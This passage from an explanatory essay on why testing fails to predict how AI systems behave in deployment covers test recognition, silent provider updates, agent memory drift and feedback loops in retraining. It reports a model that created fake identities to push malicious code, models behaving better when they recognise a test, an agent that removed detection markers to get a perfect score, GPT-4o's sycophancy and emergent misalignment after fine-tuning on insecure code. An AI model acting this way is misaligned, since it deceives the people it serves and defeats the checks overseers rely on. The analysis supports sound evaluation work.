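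The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It predicted paths partly by assigning each object a typical goal, such as following a lane, but it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally identified the danger, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

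Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had been trouble-free, the rate of serious failures could still have been as high as 6 in 100,000 trips, by the rule of three. Trips on which nobody crossed in front of the car also provided no evidence about how it would respond to a person crossing.

The crash is only partly an example of the limits of testing. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the human operator, who was looking at a phone, to watch the road. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB also concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk of people crossing mid-block. The company's operators had occasionally met people doing this, and their training covered it, but the software's list of goals did not include it.

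Programmers had also written the rules about discarding positions and delaying the brakes, so a conventional test might well have caught these faults. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, later drove a standard car of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid radar interference, either stopped the car in time or greatly reduced its speed. A well-chosen test like this can reveal more than thousands of miles of ordinary driving.

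### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A language model can detect signs of a test in the text it receives, such as an implausible company name or a task that looks designed to provoke misbehaviour. If it behaves better when it detects them, it will misbehave less often in tests than in use.

Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of the 10,000 tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 1,000 provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000, and the tests cannot rule out 30,000 failures a day. To make this correction, the tester has to know how many tests the chatbot recognised. The chatbot's own statements are an imperfect guide to this, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving any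 differently.

Tests can also involve real people in ways their designers did not intend. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) reported it as the latest in a series of unauthorised actions by AI models. The Institute says no harm resulted.

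*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the Institute published in October 2026, found that the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful, but that its answers did not predict what it did. A developer who tested it only by asking for its opinion would have been falsely reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that they had become safer, or that they behaved better because they recognised a test.

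### Tests drawn from real use

Developers could avoid several of these problems by testing on a random sample of real requests instead of inventing their own. The sample would contain cats and dogs in the right proportions without anyone having to estimate them. It would include situations that no designer had listed, as long as they were common enough. Real requests should also be harder for a model to recognise as a test. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or from a small trial release, and their forecasts depend on the test set matching real use.

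This is a good way to deal with unrepresentative tests, but it does not reduce the number of tests required. Ten thousand real requests, all handled correctly, give the same bound of 3 in 10,000. A situation that arises once in a million requests has a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample, yet it will arise about ten times a day in a service that handles 10 million requests a day. Real requests also come without known correct answers, so somebody has to decide whether each response was right.

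Past requests may not resemble future ones, either, and a new product has none. Jones and colleagues note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it, while others find new uses as models improve. Recordings are even less useful for testing agents. If a new version of the refund agent asks a question that the old one did not, the recording has no customer reply, and the tester has to invent the rest of the conversation.

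Invented tests are therefore still needed for rare situations. If 1% of customers photograph their mugs on white tablecloths, a random sample of 3,000 photographs will contain about 30 of them. Even if the damage checker gets all 30 right, its error rate on such photographs could still be nearly 10%. If the shop photographs 3,000 mugs on white tablecloths as a stress test and the checker gets them all right, that upper bound falls to 0.1%. The random sample is still useful because it shows the shop that customers use white tablecloths and how much weight to give the stress test's result.

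## Behaviour that changes after testing

The fourth assumption is that the system tested is the system used. Learning systems can depart from it by four routes:

- They may learn from users while in operation.
- Their developers may retrain them on data that the system itself has influenced.
- A provider may change the model or the software around it.
- An agent may accumulate memories that affect how it handles later tasks.

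### Learning from users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. The company had run user studies and stress tests beforehand. Within a day, users had got Tay to post many hateful messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

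Some of Tay's worst tweets came from users telling it to repeat what they typed, according to Neowin's *Microsoft*, a news report on the apology. Tay would have done this before learning anything from users, and a tester could have discovered it with a single message. The posts that did come from learning were harder to anticipate, because they depended on what users had taught Tay since the tests. To reproduce one, a tester would have needed the same conversations in the same order.

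Most chatbots' weights now stay fixed while people use them. Developers collect conversations and later train a new version, which they can test before release.

### Retraining on data the system has influenced

Suppose the shop trains a model to predict what share of its mug sales will be blue, and gives blue mugs space on its home page in proportion to the prediction. With no blue mugs on the home page, 20% of buyers choose blue. Every percentage point in the prediction adds half a point to blue's actual share, because people buy what they see. If the prediction is θ, the actual share is

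y = 20 + 0.5θ

The shop trains its first model on sales from before the change, and the held-out test confirms the prediction of 20%. Then the home page starts using it, and blue's share rises to 30%. The shop retrains the model on the new sales, and the loop continues:

| Model | Prediction | Actual share once the home page uses it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Second | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
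| Third | 35% | 37.5% | 2.5 points |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 38.75% | 1.25 points |

Every model passes its held-out test, because the test data predate its use, but is then wrong about the sales it helps to cause. The errors shrink with each retraining until the prediction reaches 40%, where predicted and actual shares match (20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40) and retraining changes nothing. The model is now accurate, but a manager who read its prediction as a measure of what customers like would credit blue with twice its original share.

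If each point of prediction added 1.2 points instead of half a point, the loop would not settle. The predictions would go from 20% to 44% to 73%, and then blue mugs would fill the page.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. They proved that repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model. How weak the response must be depends on the shape of the loss function. For squared error in the mug example, sales must change by less than one point for each point of change in the prediction. They also simulated loan applicants who adjusted their details to suit a credit-scoring model. Retraining settled when the applicants adjusted a little, but not when they adjusted a lot. Each new model fitted the applicants it had been trained on, so a test on those applicants could not have shown whether retraining would settle.

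### Changes made by the provider

Many businesses rent a model over the internet, so the provider decides when it changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see but is not publicly disclosed. A provider can alter the system without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), adjusting a safety filter, or sending requests to different servers.

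Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began behaving differently after an update in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software that feeds Grok its input added outdated instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. The next day Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without being asked to. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

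xAI's engineers found the responsible lines by experiment, removing instructions and watching what changed. The company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. If so, any test of the model alone, however thorough, would have given the same result before and after the update. xAI did not explain what testing the update itself had gone through. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents that year in which X's users got a Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed the other two on rogue employees.

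In August and early September 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the software and hardware that run the model.

1. From 5 August, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made things worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went astray. A user whose request reached the wrong server would probably stay on it for the rest of the conversation.

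2. On 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

3. Also on 25 August, new code triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most likely next tokens, and the fault sometimes made it drop the likeliest one. Engineers had worked around a related bug the previous December. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, and so exposed the deeper fault.

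Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the damage. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a slightly faulty server could still produce a passable final answer. The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic opened a public incident only in September, about a month after the misrouting began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

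In 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton answered similar complaints by explaining that the company loads every copy of Claude from the same file, which never changes. He said he could see nowhere that drift could occur (quoted in Willison, 2024). All three of the 2025 bugs were outside that file, so they did not require it to change.

Providers also change the weights on purpose, as OpenAI did in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

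### Memory that an agent accumulates

The shop's refund agent could start behaving differently without any update if it keeps notes. Suppose it saves a summary of every conversation, along with the customer's rating, and looks up similar cases before it answers. Its memory is empty when the shop tests it. Three months later it holds thousands of conversations, in which customers gave five stars if they got a refund and one star if they didn't. An agent that searches its memory for what worked will find that refunds led to high ratings, and may start approving requests that the shop's policy forbids, even though its weights and instructions haven't changed since the test.

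Shuai Shao and colleagues studied this kind of change in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They examined agents that improve themselves by retraining their model, storing experience, building tools or rearranging their own workflow. Agents refused harmful requests less reliably as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security holes through the tools they made and reused. The problems appeared even in agents built on some of the strongest models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

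An agent that edits itself can also interfere with the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program while the underlying model stays fixed. It tests each new version on programming problems, and its success rate on a set from SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked it to stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' code used to detect the false reports.

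If an agent's experience is stored outside the model, the shop can delete a bad memory without retraining the model. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose rules for an agent's memory that cover what the agent may write, where each item came from, when it expires, and how to delete it. Their paper is conceptual and includes no tests of these rules. Anthropic already describes a process called "dreaming", in which Claude organises its memory and corrects mistakes. A tester can rerun the tests with a saved copy of the memory, but if each customer's agent has a separate memory, each agent has to be tested separately.

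### Tracking 189 endpoints

Incidents that companies have explained publicly show that hosted models change, but not how often. To measure this, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each an address where a provider serves one model) across ten providers for over four months.

Their method uses very little text. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers wobble from one request to the next because of rounding, so a single comparison would prove nothing. The researchers therefore compared averages. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i over 24 hourly samples, and b̄ᵢ is its average over the next 24, the measure of change across m tokens is

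S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

They reported a change only if S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule excludes small shifts.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints but could not confirm them. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and some changes may have been harmless. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

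Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that any company can run them, even though the published weights stay the same. The sample contained more of these models, but that does not seem to explain the result. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, counting each endpoint's time separately, and none was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 years, or about one per endpoint per year. These seven compete to run the same models cheaply and may adjust their software more often, though the data are not enough to confirm that.

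Hourly tracking by this method would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions. In trials on small models with known modifications, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through a popular gateway returned the probabilities it needs. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), avoids this requirement by searching for prompts for which a model's two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny change to the model can then noticeably alter how often each token appears. The paper reports using this approach on 131 endpoints.

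A monitor that runs a test every hour, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm each time, will raise about 438 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this with e-values. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often it is checked. A monitor that raises the alarm at 20 can therefore run indefinitely with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

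### Which model did the evaluation describe?

Developers publish safety evaluations of their models, and a hospital or a regulator might rely on one when approving a product. That makes sense only if the model they use is the one the developer evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders could establish this for nine companies that offer their own models over the internet, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek:

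| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a date or version | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Names the exact fixed version that it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not connect these names to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a version customers can request. Anthropic is the only company that names the version it evaluated, and it earned only partial credit because some of its results are the highest scores from several internal versions.

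A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes many times. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of different systems across ten releases in 19 months. The company listed these releases in its release notes, so customers could have followed them, but a program that kept requesting "deepseek-chat" would have switched models each time.

The zero in the last row means that customers have to take each company's word that the model it serves is the one it evaluated, not that any company served a different one. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The gap is technically avoidable, at least for the model itself. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the deployment is identical. Independent testing could offer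 another check, but Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

### A better average with new mistakes

Even a customer who knows about an update can misjudge it by looking only at the average. Suppose the shop tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions before and after an update, and the number of correct answers rises from 900 to 920. The answers might have changed like this:

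| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 60 answers and broke 40. Researchers call the broken answers negative flips. The two averages alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 80. They matter most to people who relied on the answers that used to be right. If 30 of the 40 concern refunds on sale items, staff who had stopped checking those replies will now send out wrong ones, and because the average improved, they will see no reason to start checking again.

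Some flips are random and would appear even if the shop reran the old version. The shop therefore needs to run the old version at least twice to learn how many flips to expect by chance, then repeat the 40 broken questions several times on both versions.

A change can also make an answer unusable for one purpose but not for another. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its programming answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version added around its code. A person could easily delete them, but a program that tried to run the answer as it was would fail. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite this as a drop without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different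 versions.

### Regression sets, drift statistics and gates

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that a system must keep getting right. The shop might include its most common questions, every serious mistake it has corrected, and the requests where an error would do the most harm. The shop reruns these cases after each change and compares the results case by case. Developers gradually fit a system to any test they use repeatedly, so Abbas and colleagues recommend also testing each update on a fresh set of shifted data.

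A drift statistic measures how much behaviour has changed, without judging whether the change is good. Abbas and colleagues suggest the share of requests for which two versions choose a different type of outcome:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here g gives the type of outcome for request x, such as paying a refund, refusing it or passing the case to staff. Suppose an update makes the refund agent pay 25 requests out of 1,000 that it used to pass to staff, and pass on 25 that it used to pay. The totals don't change, but D is 5%, and the shop has 50 cases to inspect. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D doesn't detect changes within an outcome type. If the agent still answers a question about deadlines but now gives the wrong date, D stays at zero, so the shop has to score the content separately.

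A compatibility gate uses such measurements to decide whether an update needs review. Chishti and colleagues describe one for an assistant that writes code. The business states what it requires in each area of risk. In their example, over 95% of the database code must pass its tests, every piece of structured output must be valid, and the security tests must find no violations. The gate checks each area separately, so better database code cannot make up for a security hole. If the update fails any requirement, the business reviews it before adopting it, and may rewrite its prompts or switch to a fallback.

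Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, each run three to five times. Database and authentication code held up well, while structured output varied more between models. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. They took this as a sign of a silent change, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. They chose their thresholds by intuition and left open how to set them properly. The rule of three applies here too, so 300 valid outputs in a row still allow a failure rate of 1%.

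Gates work only if the business can refuse an update. A shop that requests a specific version can test the next one before switching, at least until the provider retires the old one. A silent update reaches customers before the shop has tested it, so the shop can only detect the change afterwards and limit the damage.

### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its software every few months might have to apply each time. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, and the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

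For example, the manufacturer of a device that screens retinal photographs for eye disease may expect to add support for a new camera. The guidance recommends that the plan contain three parts.

1. A description of the modifications states exactly what will change, such as retraining the model on photographs from the new camera, and what effect the manufacturer expects on performance. It also states whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same one.

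2. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers how the company will collect data and keep test data apart from training data, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and by what margin, and how it will release the update and inform users.

3. An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

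The FDA reviews the plan with the device. If it approves both, the manufacturer can later add the camera without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the retrained model passes. A change the plan does not describe, such as detecting a second disease, has to go through the ordinary process.

The manufacturer commits to a test and a passing score before it trains the new model, so it cannot pick a lenient test after seeing the results. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresees and controls. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a new version from a model provider, an edited prompt template or an updated set of reference documents can alter a regulated product without any visible change to its code. A manufacturer that rents its model from a supplier cannot test every change unless the supplier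 announces them all.

### Were these just ordinary bugs?

Sceptics can argue that several of these cases have little to do with learning. xAI's update brought back outdated instructions. Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers, misconfigured some machines and ran into a compiler fault. Any large website can have these problems, and engineers have long used code review, automated tests and gradual releases to catch them. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. He noted that Anthropic planned to respond by relying even more on evaluations of the model's output.

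Arithmetic supports this criticism in the case of the misrouting. If correctly routed requests succeed 90% of the time and misrouted ones 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers overall success from 90% to 89.76%. Anthropic would have needed about 250,000 evaluation runs before the change and another 250,000 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that drop in the outputs. A conventional check that compared each request's type with the server that handled it could have found the fault almost at once. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, about 740 runs each before and after the change would have been enough, but only if they went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use, and has added a test for unexpected characters.

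Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in March and April 2026, one of which introduced an ordinary software bug that conventional checks missed. The software was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, but it kept discarding it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of them. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

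The other two changes contained no coding error. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster, knowing from its tests that quality would drop slightly, and reversed the decision when users objected. It also added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If the score fell from 90% to 87%, detecting the drop reliably would take about 1,800 runs of each version. The instruction was clear and limited length as intended, so no programmer could have found the problem by reading it.

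Users noticed the change first. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 files of recorded sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away. InfoQ (2026) cautions that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the analysis. Anthropic's staff had mostly been using different builds from the public one, so the company now requires more of them to use the public build. It also promised to run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt and to release risky changes gradually.

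The objection is therefore right about xAI's outdated instructions and Anthropic's misrouted requests. It is only partly right about changes to prompts and settings, because engineers know what they edited but need large evaluations to learn what the edit did. It does not apply to the mug predictions or the refund agent's memory. Standard practice is to retest a program whenever somebody edits it, but when behaviour changes through use, no edit prompts a test, so the shop has to retest on a schedule.

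## Side effects of training that no one planned

The fifth assumption is that parts that work separately also work together. At the shop's checkout, editing the sales tax code cannot change the shipping fee unless the two share some value, which anyone can check by reading the code. The shop's chatbot uses the same weights for all its answers, instead of separate parts for refunds, deadlines and gift advice, so training it to write better refund replies changes weights that it also uses to recommend gifts.

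*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers change the values of one input to a model, the next training run may change how much the model relies on all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing a learning setting or how data is selected.

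The paper, by engineers at Google, also explains how improving one part of a system can make the whole worse. Suppose the damage checker overestimates the chance of damage by ten percentage points for dark mugs, and a second model uses its output to decide refunds. The second model learns to subtract the extra ten points. When engineers correct the checker, its test score goes up, but the refund model keeps subtracting the ten points and starts refusing refunds that the shop owes.

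Systems that combine several models have a similar weakness. Suppose three damage checkers vote on 100 photographs. Each is wrong about ten of them, and no two are wrong about the same one, so the majority is always right. Engineers then retrain the first checker, which is now wrong about only six photographs, but the second checker is also wrong about five of those. The accuracy of the vote falls from 100% to 95%, even though the first checker's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%.

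Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping models separate where a problem divides naturally, freezing a copy of any input that comes from another model until someone has checked the new version, and measuring results for each kind of case as well as overall. These precautions help with systems made of several models, but they cannot separate the skills inside one chatbot. Most changes probably have tiny effects on most answers, so the principle that "changing anything changes everything" is an exaggeration, but a tester cannot find out which changes have large effects by reading the weights.

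### Ten changes and 1,024 versions

Suppose a developer has ten candidate changes to a model's training. Each can be included or left out, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. Testing the version with no changes and each change alone covers 11 of them and leaves 1,013 untested. Testing every pair of changes as well would cover another 45 and leave 968.

A conventional checkout program with ten optional features also has 1,024 versions, but its testers can rule out most interactions by reading the code. They can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of features with as few as six versions, and they can switch features on and off with almost no effort. Every new version of a trained model needs its own training run, and the tester then has to distinguish the effect of the changes from ordinary differences between training seeds.

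The developer will release only one of the 1,024 versions, and can and should test that one thoroughly. But good results for the separate changes then count for little, and the final tests have to find every problem. If they find one, the developer still has to work out which changes caused it. Anthropic's engineers could remove lines from a prompt one at a time and see what happened, but removing a change to the training process means training the model again.

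### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers often test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for release.

The April 2025 update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own answers with several such signals at once and decide how much weight each one gets. The new signal was a reasonable thing to try, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

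Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different groups of users, and the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

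None of the release tests measured sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI's staff had been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet produced a test that a model had to pass. The company had to choose between good measurements and a few testers' vague unease, and it relied on the measurements.

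The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

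In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account that followed, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates. OpenAI conceded that "our evals won't catch everything".

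OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, so although each change "looked beneficial", every one of them might have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing. The A/B tests were also weak evidence, because the company's usual measures for them include the same thumbs ratings that training had begun to reward.

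### How two small changes can tip the balance

Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot whether a plan to sell hand-painted mugs is any good, and it isn't. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward, which measures accuracy and usefulness, and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval carries a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

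flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, so w is about 29%. Training favours the honest answer when w is lower than this and the flattering answer when it is higher.

Two teams each propose a new reward signal with 15% of the weight. One signal uses thumbs ratings, and the other uses whether the customer comes back the next day. Suppose both signals give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

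| Version | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | honest |
| Either change alone | 15% | 0.74 | 0.645 | honest |
| Both changes | 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | flattering |

Each team can truthfully report that its change, on its own, leaves the honest answer ahead. Each change takes 0.105 off the honest answer's lead, and the effects add up. A test that records only which answer wins shows no difference until the lead is gone. Measuring the lead would show it falling from 0.2 to 0.095 after one change, so a developer could see that a second change of the same size would wipe it out.

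In real training, nobody has a table like this, because a model can give countless kinds of answer and the reward signals are often learning systems themselves. Measuring the lead also helps only if someone has already thought to compare honest answers with flattering ones.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Training a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*,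 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what the developers intended.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that about 20% of the GPT-4o model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues used control conditions to find the cause. A model they trained on secure code stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. In another control, the training answers contained insecure code, but the users had asked for it, saying they needed it for a computer security class. That training did not make the model broadly misaligned either, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code.

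Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and insecure code reduced alignment in all four. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank" and "Start a Ponzi scheme". Training on correct advice had no such effect.

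Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only when three-quarters of the code examples were bad. A company that fine-tuned a model on carelessly checked advice might therefore cause the problem by accident. Wang and colleagues accept that their data were artificial. When they trained on ordinary text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before the training.

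A tester following normal practice would check the insecure-code model on programming tasks and find the security holes, but would have no obvious reason to ask the model for ways to make money.

### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate while learning to predict text. Some are malicious, and these are more likely to write insecure code or give bad advice. Fine-tuning on such code or advice strengthens a malicious character because this lowers the training loss. The same character then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

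To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns. One pattern, normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. Changing the pattern and observing the result gives better evidence than a correlation.

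Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. Using the original model's internal activity, they measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models gave more malicious answers to questions closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They also rewrote medical advice as short computer programs containing the same advice, and insecure code as conversations. These format changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

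Their most direct evidence against a single cause came from an experiment on one model. They took the internal pattern associated with misalignment from insecure code and removed it from a copy of the model trained on bad medical advice, and the copy became more misaligned. Wang and colleagues had also found that insecure code activated a different mix of patterns than bad advice did, so several personas might be involved instead of one.

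If misalignment depends on a question's distance from the fine-tuning data, testers could concentrate on the closest questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity inside a model before fine-tuning helps to predict which answers will become misaligned. However, Li and colleagues calculated their correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so individual answers are harder to predict. They also selected questions that a model could answer maliciously and scored the answers for malice. Their method can therefore predict where a known kind of failure will be worst, but testers cannot use it to find out what kind of failure to look for.

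### What later experiments found

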